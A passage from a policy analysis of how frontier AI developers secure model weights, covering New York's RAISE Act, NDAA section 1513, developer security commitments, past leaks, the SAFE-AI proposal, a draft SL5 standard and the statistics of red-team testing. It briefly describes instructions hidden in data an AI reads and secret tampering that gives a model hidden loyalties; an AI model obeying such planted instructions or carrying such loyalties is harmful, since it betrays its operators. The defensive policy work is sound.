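New York came closer to requiring a standard of protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. "Reasonable" is a loose term, but a court can find that a company's defences were unreasonable even if the company followed its own plan.

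Governor Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments, which bring the act into line with California's law, on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

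New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same wording as SB 53 on securing unreleased weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act also requires a public report with each new model, but the items listed in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, would not help anyone judge how well the developer guards the weights.

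New York differs from California in its choice of regulator. The amended act gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the Department of Financial Services, which already has detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. The department could specify what developers' security practices must include. It could face a legal challenge if it tried to impose a minimum level of security, because the amendments moved the act away from setting one.

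### Section 1513: an AI framework built on CMMC

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defence policy act that became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The Secretary must then amend the Pentagon's contract rules, or take similar action, so that AI contractors have to follow the framework. In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, calls this order from Congress an important first.

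The framework covers any AI system that the Pentagon acquires and the components used to develop and run it. These include "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code, training data and details of the methods used, so the framework would protect research know-how as well as weights. It must address threats including insiders, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft.

Section 1513 also comes closer than the EU or US state laws to requiring defences against nation-states. The framework has to give priority to the most capable AI systems, which may interest attackers most. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government computers used for purposes such as intelligence and military command. RAND's SL5 likewise draws on the standards for Top Secret information. But the act doesn't describe the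 attacker or include a test of whether a contractor could stop an attack, so the Pentagon has to decide what "similar" means.

The requirement applies only to companies with contracts or other agreements with the Pentagon. Eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed in May 2026 to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A framework enforced through contracts could thus miss a leading developer for reasons unrelated to security.

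The definition also depends on what the Pentagon has bought. A developer's newest model, still in training and not yet sold, might fall outside it even though its weights would be the most valuable to steal. The existing defence clause probably does not cover such a model either, because it protects sensitive defence information, which usually does not include a commercial model's weights.

The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect it to favour speed. They cite a January memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memo suggests his priorities but did not set the security requirements.

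The section's only deadline required the Pentagon to update the congressional defence committees on its progress by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law. The section sets no date for finishing the framework or putting it into contracts. The framework has to include its own timetable, but the Pentagon has no timetable to meet until it writes one. The section also does not require the Pentagon to publish the update, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow the work.

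Congress did set dates for related tasks. Section 1512 of the same act required a review, by 31 August 2026, of how the Pentagon secures its AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 1533 calls for a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027, and for assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues warn that even these dates may be too late when developers release new models many times a year.

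The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments in July 2026 made section 1513 harder to carry out. The Pentagon must build the AI framework on existing programmes "to the maximum extent feasible", and the act names CMMC as one of them. The suspension also covers the Pentagon's own assessments at Level 3 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). That level includes controls against state-backed intruders and would have been the natural starting point for the most capable AI. For now, an extension of CMMC would rely mainly on self-assessment.

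The underlying list of controls may change as well. The Pentagon asked contractors which of the 110 requirements reduce risk and which mostly create paperwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reads this as a sign that the Pentagon may overhaul the requirements themselves, not just how it checks them. Whoever drafts an AI framework would then have to build on a standard under revision or write separate checks for AI contractors, which the act allows because it requires the use of existing programmes only where feasible.

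The next defence bill could set a deadline for the section 1513 framework, but Congress had not finished the bill by mid-October. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by then, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The committee's summary lists no such deadline among its AI provisions. It does include security standards for AI agents and grants to help small contractors pay for CMMC Level 2 certification, which suggests that the committee still expects certification to matter.

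*H.R. 8800*, a House Armed Services Committee draft that is not yet law, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. A separate Senate bill, also not yet law, would make large AI contractors report stolen weights within 72 hours, according to Vincent.

Outside defence contracts, the federal government relies on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary regime for the most advanced models, according to Mondaq. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". Private cooperation may improve security faster than a formal rule, but the public cannot tell what the companies agreed to or whether they did it.

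### What developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published security commitments before these laws took effect. The commitments differ in how clearly they identify the attacker, and each company has kept the option to do less.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing dangerous capabilities, was the most explicit about which attackers it aimed to stop. The May 2025 version described a standard meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most employees. It covered states only if they used broad, untargeted methods, not if they singled out Anthropic. It also excluded around ten other groups with resources comparable to a state's, and "sophisticated insiders", people who have continuing access to the systems that process the weights or can request it.

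Anthropic added the insider exclusion to the policy that month, shortly before it first applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company presented the change as a clarification, while critics saw it as a retreat. With the exclusion, the standard did not promise protection against some of the people best placed to steal the weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company argued that one developer cannot achieve some protections alone, and cited RAND's view that SL5 would require government help. Anthropic reads RAND fairly, but RAND's view also supports the case for a legal requirement that binds every developer.

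Google's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version recommended roughly SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities, and up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. These were recommendations for the industry, and an earlier version said that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 described its "High" security standard by listing types of control, such as layered defences, access management and independent audits. A reader could check whether OpenAI had these controls but could not tell which attackers it expected them to stop. The company also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

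SB 53 makes some promises of this kind enforceable, but only if they appear in the framework the law requires. Anthropic publishes this framework separately from its voluntary policy. A developer can therefore keep its more ambitious aims in a document that the attorney general may not be able to enforce in the same way.

The commitments are broadly consistent with the outside estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. A company whose standard excludes targeted state attacks has not promised SL4, so a finding by reviewers that it had reached SL4 would be surprising.

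### Thefts and intrusions so far

The two leaks of weights that RAND counted came from copies the developers had shared with people they trusted, not from break-ins at the developers. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 an early version of a Mistral model appeared on the internet, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had received it early. Stronger defences around the developers' own servers would not have helped in either case, but a rule limiting who could receive a copy might have.

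Hackers and insiders have also taken documents. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

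The decision may have been reasonable on those facts, but it left the company to judge alone whether a foreign state was involved. A victim cannot always reconstruct an intrusion well enough to tell, as the Microsoft email theft showed.

In 2022 and 2023, Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software behind the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. He copied material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he meant to benefit China. The files were not model weights, and this method would be far less practical for a file of several terabytes. But the case shows that an employee with ordinary access can keep removing valuable material from a company with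 a large security team for about a year.

Attackers can also reach a developer's data through its suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had breached Mixpanel, its web analytics provider, and taken the names and email addresses of some OpenAI API customers. The attacker did not get into OpenAI's own systems. Contact details are useful for phishing, but their theft is weak evidence of how well OpenAI guards its weights.

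Distillation has left clearer evidence, because it is done through the developer's own service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act to secure weights against "transfer" would probably not apply to such campaigns.

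## Proposals for mandatory levels at AI developers

The most detailed proposal for a mandatory security level is SAFE-AI, a hypothetical regime that Mitch and colleagues designed after comparing US security rules in other industries. Unlike the EU and state laws, it would let a federal regulator set security standards for developers, inspect their sites and halt their training runs. Since then, other groups have started working on the technical standards that such a regulator would need.

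### How SAFE-AI would work

Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. The center is a Commerce Department office that evaluates models with their developers' consent. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate confirmation, to oversee major policy and enforcement decisions.

The board would sort developers into three tiers according to the computing power they used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations.

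| Tier | Operations used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10²⁶ | Plan for meeting fixed controls and outcome-based standards; regular audits; government red-team attacks; continuous reporting |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Plan for meeting fixed controls; yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Fewer than 10²³ | Registration of models; fixed controls; self-certification |

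Mitch and colleagues suggest that the fixed controls could roughly match SL3, while the outcome-based standards would aim at SL3 and SL4. For example, a standard could require developers to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from reaching, copying or altering the weights. Even a Tier 1 developer would therefore not have to reach SL5. This is a sensible limit for a first law, because RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and a company that cannot meet a requirement has a strong reason to comply only on paper.

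Developers in the top two tiers would look for weaknesses in their systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, then write a security plan for the regulator to approve. All developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Every quarter they would also report lesser incidents, such as failed intrusions, and how quickly they detected and responded to attacks.

The regulator's own staff would visit sites, interview engineers and executives, and compare each plan with what the company does. Red teams from the NSA or CISA would attack the systems of the highest-risk developers. Employees could report violations confidentially, and the law would prohibit retaliation against them.

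A developer that failed an inspection would first receive a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it, publicise the violation or, in severe cases, stop it from training or releasing a frontier model. The suggested fines range from $100,000 to $10 million plus a daily charge.

### SAFE-AI against the record

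SAFE-AI avoids several failures of the older regimes. Government inspectors would do the assessments that CMMC and FedRAMP gave to assessors chosen and paid by the company being assessed. The inspectors would have a clear legal right to inspect, which Pentagon officials in 2019 doubted they themselves had. The inspectors would also compare plans with practice, so a written plan would not count as proof of compliance.

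The small number of frontier developers also helps, since a handful of companies would probably make up most of Tier 1. Skilled inspectors would still be scarce, and Mitch and colleagues list the government's lack of expertise as one of the plan's weaknesses.

A more immediate problem is that SAFE-AI relies on NIST standards for AI security that did not exist when Mitch and colleagues wrote their report. Writing the standards and giving developers time to comply could take years, as happened with the grid's network monitoring rule. The regulator could start with outcome-based standards, but its reviewers would then have little guidance in deciding what counts as adequate.

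Another weakness of the tiers is that computing power is only a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, matching a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations would take an eighth as many two years later. The new model would fall into Tier 2, where its developer would face no outcome-based standards or government red team. After ten halvings, or six years and eight months, an equally capable model would fall into Tier 3, and its developer could certify itself.

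Distillation could shorten that time by giving small models some of a larger model's abilities with little compute. Developers would also report their own computing totals, which would give them some of the freedom utilities once had to decide which of their assets were critical.

Computing power has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, so the regulator could require protection before there are any weights to steal. A test of the model's abilities would come later. The board could also lower the computing thresholds without a new law. Combining a computing threshold with later ability tests would catch more of the dangerous models than either method alone.

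### Two weaker variants

Mitch and colleagues also designed two voluntary regimes for developers. Under the first, SecureAI, the White House budget office would extend FedRAMP to companies whose models federal agencies use. This would close a gap that currently allows a developer to offer a model to agencies through an authorised cloud service without applying the full set of controls to the systems it develops the model on.

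SecureAI has three levels, based on the data a model handles and the decisions it informs. The lowest corresponds to SL1 to SL3 and the middle one to SL4. The highest, for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data, corresponds to SL5, so it is stricter than anything in SAFE-AI. But developers could avoid it by declining that work, and some might do so if the requirements are very strict. SecureAI would also let developers choose their own accredited assessors, repeating a weakness of FedRAMP.

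Under the second variant, an industry consortium would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified models. Companies would join voluntarily but would then have to accept the consortium's decisions, and a company that did not fix problems could lose its certificate. Utilities similarly help write the CIP standards, but the consortium would have no equivalent of FERC to reject a weak draft and no law to back its penalties.

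Under a fourth option, the government would offer companies voluntary help with security standards, threat intelligence, red-team tests and staff vetting, without a compliance regime. Mitch and colleagues rate all four approaches as follows.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
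| Industry certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements about untested designs. SAFE-AI's "high" rating for likelihood of compliance rests on its legal authority and wide coverage, but defence contractors have had a legal duty to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017, and many still do not meet them. SAFE-AI would achieve better compliance only if its inspections took place, and the suspension of CMMC shows that a government can withdraw such checks after years of preparation.

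The power grid's experience only partly supports Mitch and colleagues' view that companies might follow their own rules more faithfully, because the utilities' first standards let most of them report that they owned nothing critical.

### A first draft of a standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a preliminary version of the missing technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded a year earlier. The task force's technical group has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators.

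The standard's acknowledgements list the heads of security at OpenAI and the data-centre company Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though being listed does not imply endorsement. Their expertise should make the standard more practical. But if a regulator adopted it, some of the contributors' employers would have helped write their own rules, as utilities do.

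The standard is an overlay, a set of additions and settings for NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that many high-security organisations already use. It covers 43 controls in 10 families, including access control, physical protection, staff and supply chains. It leaves out many ordinary controls that SL5 also requires, but later versions are supposed to add them.

The first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants developers to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching to it within six months of deciding to. Nobody could build a shielded facility or design a new chip in six months. Chipmakers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, so a developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later chip.

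Under the standard, the most sensitive weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only tested and digitally signed code. The surrounding rooms would follow US intelligence agencies' rules for secure facilities, including shielding to stop spies from reconstructing data from the radio signals of electronic equipment. At least two authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone was inside.

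Some of the requirements have no off-the-shelf solution:

- **Chips.** An AI chip should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server it is plugged into. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and the protections sold commercially do not cover physical attacks on the chip.
- **Staff vetting.** Private employers cannot match the background checks behind a government security clearance. The standard sets five levels of vetting and monitoring, but Thiergart and colleagues say that developers may need the government's help or new legal powers.
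- **Hostile data.** An attacker can hide instructions or corrupted examples in material that an AI model will read. No known method reliably detects this when the attacker is sophisticated, so the standard requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area, screen it and invest in research.

Encrypted links between distant sites also may not withstand a state-level attacker, so the standard requires developers to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

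The standard also repeats a known weakness by having a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such certification provides meaningful assurance. The experience of defence contractors suggests it would provide little without an outside check.

The task force's plans include a new version, implementation guidance and work with NIST on voluntary industry standards, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a related standard against secret changes to a model, such as hidden loyalties to whoever tampered with it. This standard would build on SL4 and SL5 but has also yet to be written.

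### Evidence for one control

The standard's control against data theft, SC-7(10), shows what an assessor could check. It requires a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, as RAND suggested for SL4, and regular tests of whether data can get out. NIST publishes general procedures for assessing the controls in its catalogue, which assessors can adapt. For this control, convincing evidence would include:

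1. **A complete map of connections.** The assessor would compare the map with the cables on site and confirm that every outbound route passes through a limiter.
2. **A calculation of the limit.** If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the theft should take at least a year, the limit must be about 63 kilobytes per second. That still leaves room for roughly 10,000 words of text per second.
3. **A live test.** Using an administrator's account inside the enclave, the assessor would try to raise the limit and send out a worthless file faster than the limit allows.
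4. **Records.** These would include the developer's own test results, the amount of data that left each day and a log of every encrypted drive that staff removed.

This is stronger evidence than an auditor gets from a utility's dated records of software updates, because the assessor can measure the result directly. However, the standard does not set the limit or the testing frequency. An assessor could confirm that the limiter holds data to 63 kilobytes per second but would have no agreed rule for deciding whether a year is long enough.

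If a developer kept the same weights in five enclaves, a thief with access to all of them could take a different fifth from each and have the complete weights in 73 days. An assessor would therefore need to check the combined limit for all copies. The method assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer would need other controls if that were no longer true.

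### Why ordinary data-centre standards leave gaps

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, helps explain why a regulator could not simply apply existing rules. It examines how well widely used standards fit a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. These standards include NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, which is the source of defence contractors' 110 requirements. The paper finds that many of the controls are still useful, but that they were not designed for AI training.

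Ordinary data centres put many of their defences where traffic enters and leaves. But during training, huge amounts of data move between chips inside the building, often too fast for normal monitoring tools to inspect. The systems that manage the machines are another weak point, because an intruder who controls them may be able to spread through the whole cluster. Developers also have limited power to demand better security from hardware suppliers, because they depend on only a few of them.

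Training creates an additional target because developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model that let them resume after a fault. A stolen checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, but existing standards don't adequately cover controls on access to checkpoints. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a cluster during a suspected attack because the lost computing time is so expensive. Standards for commercial data centres rarely require enough protection against stray electronic signals.

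The foundation recommends starting with the strictest set of controls in NIST's catalogue and adding an overlay for AI. Thiergart and colleagues chose the same general approach a month later. A regulator would then not have to start from scratch. But the foundation's findings cast doubt on the plan in section 1513 to build an AI framework on CMMC, because CMMC takes its basic requirements from one of the standards in which the foundation found gaps.

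### A government programme instead of a mandate

Nevo, the lead researcher behind RAND's security levels, has proposed that the government develop much of the protection itself. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls for a national programme lasting two to three years. The White House would coordinate work on software, hardware, staff, facilities and security operations.

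Government agencies would share tools for finding software flaws and protecting hardware against tampering. They would also develop better screening for AI staff, which might require changes to employment law. Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.

The most expensive part would be secure data centres. The government would start with small pilot data centres that run models but do not train them, which could also be used to secure a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training. It would then build full-scale SL5 facilities at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them in partnership with private companies, much as it does its national energy laboratories.

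Teams from the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them. They could exploit secret software flaws, break into buildings, deceive staff and start with an employee's login. These tests would be more frequent than those at nuclear plants and banks, and much closer to a real intelligence operation.

The programme addresses a problem that SAFE-AI does not solve, which is that a legal duty does not give a company access to classified methods or government background checks. But the programme would not itself oblige any developer to use the results. Nevo leaves open whether adoption should later be compulsory, rewarded or voluntary. If it stayed voluntary, the government could build an excellent facility and developers could still keep their best models elsewhere.

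### Cost, speed and competition

SAFE-AI would impose the heaviest burden of the four approaches that Mitch and colleagues compared. They rank the burdens without estimating the costs, though they note that US regulators must normally estimate the cost of new security rules in advance. For SL5 facilities, Nevo proposes that the government lead construction, which would move much of the cost from developers to taxpayers. That is easier to justify if the main benefit is to national security, but the companies would benefit too.

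The objection about delay is more serious. Researchers normally write and run code interactively, but inside a Weight Enclave they would have to wait for each program to pass testing and receive a digital signature. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delay by allowing quicker experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, where programs cannot directly reach the most sensitive weights. This would help with much of the work, but researchers who study or adjust the weights themselves would still lose time.

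Nevo replies that developers should prepare the defences now and decide later whether to use them. Preparation alone would slow research very little, and nobody would have to agree today on how dangerous future models will be. However, the decision could come too late, because even if a developer could switch to SL5 in six months, a state could steal the weights during that time.

Security rules can also favour large companies, since a small one may have no security team. SAFE-AI's tiers are supposed to prevent this, and a company that can afford a training run above 10²⁶ operations is not small. The bottom tier is harder to justify, because its developers would have to adopt the same fixed controls, perhaps at about SL3, even for a small model of little use to a thief. A minimum size would help, as would an exemption like the one in the EU Code for models weaker than those anyone can download.

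A US law could also slow American companies while foreign rivals carried on as before. Supporters can reply that weak security helps rivals too, because one theft could let a rival catch up. This argument is strongest when the rival is behind and able to steal the weights. It is less convincing if the rival can build comparable models itself, because the law would then delay the American developer without protecting much of a lead.

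### If the know-how leaks anyway

Another objection is that model weights are the wrong thing to guard, because stolen know-how stays useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods made computing power about three times as effective each year. A competitor that stole a year's worth of these improvements might therefore need only a third of the computing power to reach the same result.

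Know-how can also leak through a short conversation, a conference talk or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain it. The experts they consulted considered human spying and staff mistakes highly feasible routes even for the weakest attackers. A law that protected only the weights would leave these routes open.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe protecting know-how as difficult but "not intractable", and propose five security levels for it to match those for weights. Their main recommendation is to divide up information so that few people or computers hold a complete idea. The lower levels mostly extend normal business security. The top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, which would disrupt research more than guarding a file of weights on a few servers would.

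Protecting know-how also depends partly on protecting weights, because a thief may be able to work out some of a developer's methods from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore start with suitable protection for the weights and add further measures for know-how.

The objection supports a mandate that covers more than weights, as section 1513 does, but it does little to justify leaving the weights unprotected. Weights and know-how also do not need the same level of security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and the second level for its know-how if it thought the weights were the more likely target. A law could likewise require strict protection for weights and ordinary good practice for know-how, without restricting where researchers travel or whom they talk to.

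## Whether resistance to state-level attackers can be verified

An assessor can sometimes prove that a developer falls short of SL4 or SL5, since one successful break-in is enough, but cannot prove that it meets either level. Whether it does depends on what a foreign intelligence service would achieve if it tried, and no inspection, failed attack or year without a known breach can establish that. A regulator would have to rely on evidence that makes it more or less likely that the developer meets the level. That evidence can be fairly strong for SL3, but it is patchy for SL4 and weak for SL5.

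*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why this imbalance exists throughout computer security. Nobody can disprove a prediction that someone will eventually break into a system, because the break-in may not have happened yet. For the same reason, nobody can observe that a system is secure.

RAND's SL4 attacker has 100 specialists and one year. Because of that time limit, events could at least refute a prediction that such an attack would fail. The definition of SL5 is looser, requiring only that a developer's resistance "could plausibly be claimed". A developer could therefore lose its weights to a leading state and still argue that it had met the definition, so a law would need firmer wording. RAND (2024) itself calls the task of judging which real systems meet its requirements "challenging and even controversial".

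### Controls found in place

Assessors learn most from an inspection when they find that a control is missing. A developer that does not limit who can copy the weights is not at SL4, however good its other defences are. When a control is present and working, assessors know only that one route of attack is harder to use.

Some of the controls are hard to inspect because nobody has defined them precisely. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and guidance. They found no detailed standard for some measures, including decoy systems that expose intruders, practice attempts to steal the weights, and the "four independent security layers" required at SL4. If the same administrator controls a firewall and a login system, one assessor might count two independent layers and another only one.

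An assessor also cannot check a control that nobody has a way to install. One example is a monitor on the traffic between AI chips, because the Foundation for American Innovation found no points where that traffic could be inspected.

The list may also omit a route that an attacker would use. When someone discovers such a route, the usual response is to add another control. Herley points out that a new attack can justify adding a control, but no observation can show that an existing control is unnecessary. Lists therefore tend to grow, and their items are hard to rank.

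Herley's argument may be too pessimistic for large industries. A regulator could compare breach rates among thousands of companies with and without a control, which would give some idea of its value. There are too few frontier developers for such a comparison.

Even a mathematical proof of security has limits. Researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, let information flow through its storage only as its security policy allowed. *SoK* (2024), a paper on guarantees in software security, recounts that a processor flaw called Spectre violated that property five years later. The proof covered the software but not the chip it ran on. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes formal verification of key hardware, which would close some such gaps but would still depend on assumptions about what an attacker can do.

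### Red teams that failed to get in

A red team that reaches the weights has shown that the developer's defences can fail, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that those defences would withstand a state-level attacker.

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 10%, 29 attempts would all fail only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047), so an assessor who saw 29 failures in a row could be 95% confident that *p* was below 10%. At the same confidence level, a single failed attempt shows only that *p* is below 95%.

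| Chance of success to rule out | Failures needed in a row | Time at one attempt every three years, the usual interval for EU banks | Time at one attempt a quarter, the interval Nevo proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 years | 1.25 years |
| 20% | 14 | 42 years | 3.5 years |
| 10% | 29 | 87 years | 7.25 years |
| 5% | 59 | 177 years | 14.75 years |
| 1% | 299 | 897 years | 74.75 years |

RAND's definitions do not specify how low an attack's chance of success has to be. If "likely" means only that an attack fails more often than it succeeds, five failed attempts would be enough evidence. But a state can try again, and seven independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give it a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

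The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. A frontier developer will probably build new data centres and train several generations of models in seven years, so the first failures in the series would be weak evidence about its defences at the end.

Real attempts are not independent either, because a red team tends to reuse the methods it knows, and a second team may have learned the same ones. If 29 attempts use only five different approaches, they provide about as much evidence as five independent attempts, which would rule out only a chance of success above 45%.

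More seriously, a leading state may have methods that no tester has. Suppose it uses such a method in one operation out of five, and the method always works. Even if tests had shown that its other operations had less than a 10% chance of succeeding, its overall chance of success could still be as high as 28%. More tests with known methods could never bring that limit below 20%.

Like the red teams that test banks, testers would also have much less time and fewer people than a state, and could not bribe or threaten an engineer. Ten testers working for three months provide 2.5 person-years of effort, which is close to what RAND's SL3 attacker has. The SL4 attacker has 100 person-years, or 40 times as much. If the SL5 attacker's 1,000 specialists work for three years, they provide 3,000 person-years, or 1,200 times as much as the testers.

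Government teams can narrow the gap between the time testers have and the time state-level attackers have. According to Mitch and colleagues, commercial red-team tests typically last two to three months, whereas a CISA team spent eight months testing one federal agency.

Testers can also save time by attacking one layer at a time. Suppose an SL4 system has four independent layers and an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Testers would need 369 failed attempts on the whole system to show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than this. If they instead start just outside each layer in turn, they need only 13 failed attempts per layer, or 52 in all.

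That saving disappears if the layers are not independent. If one administrator's account opens all four, an attacker needs only that account. The Microsoft key defeated several barriers in this way, opening consumer, business and government mailboxes. Assessors should therefore look for accounts, keys and suppliers that several layers share. They would need to see the system's design and code, which RAND already recommends giving to red teams at SL3.

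### A history without known breaches

No theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Llama and Mistral leaks involved copies that the developers had chosen to share.

This record is better evidence about criminals than about intelligence services. A theft by criminals would probably become known, because they might demand a ransom or sell the weights, but an intelligence service would try to keep its theft secret.

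The sample would also be small. If five developers each went three years without a theft, there would be 15 company-years of data. The method used for red teams would then put the annual chance of theft below 18%, with 95% confidence. Three years without a theft at one developer would rule out only an annual chance above 63%.

Both figures assume that every theft becomes known. If only half of thefts become known, the limit of 18% rises to 36%. If one in five does, the limit rises to about 90%, and the record provides almost no evidence. According to RAND's experts, most of the best-resourced state attacks stay secret, so the one-in-five case may be the closest to reality.

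A clean record can also mean that nobody has made a serious attempt. Herley reports using a six-letter password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but that does not show the password was strong. Past models were less valuable than current ones, so states may have put less effort into stealing them.

A developer's record of no detected thefts would mean more if the developer could show that it would have noticed one. For example, an outside team could try to move a worthless file out of the protected network at unannounced times. If the developer's staff caught 19 of 20 attempts, the lack of real alarms would be some evidence that nobody had used similar methods, but no evidence about thieves with better methods.

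### Who could do the assessing

An assessor of SL4 or SL5 would need to know how intelligence services work, hold a security clearance and be independent of the developer. It is not publicly known how many people meet all three conditions. Of the 32 experts RAND's researchers interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and another four had done so in the past, which suggests that many experts have ties to developers.

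US government red teams are the obvious candidates for testing resistance to state-level attackers. Mitch and colleagues describe teams at the NSA, CISA and the military services, some of which use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese and Russian hackers. The teams also have experience with isolated networks that hold secrets, which SL5 facilities would resemble. They already offer free tests to defence contractors and critical infrastructure companies.

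However, these teams are short-staffed. They have trouble recruiting and keeping people, and demand for their work within the Pentagon is high. CISA's red team lost staff after government efficiency reviews in early 2025. The agency that handles security clearances has a large backlog, and only US citizens can get a clearance, which would exclude many AI specialists.

Even the NSA could not reproduce every attack, because it does not know all of its rivals' methods and has reason to hold back some of its own. Using a secret software flaw in a test could reveal it, and an agency that wants the flaw for its own operations may not take that risk.

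Developers may also be reluctant to give the government access because they worry about trade secrets, customers' privacy, interruptions to their work, or findings that lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the testers explain each step to the developer's security staff as they go. These would build trust and find flaws but would be poor evidence of whether the staff could detect a real intruder. A mandate would eventually need unannounced tests as well.

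An assessor with deep access would also become a target, because its files would describe the developer's defences and their weaknesses, including some not yet fixed. An assessor that inspected several developers would hold such files on all of them. A spy who could not get a job at a developer might find it easier to get one at the assessor.

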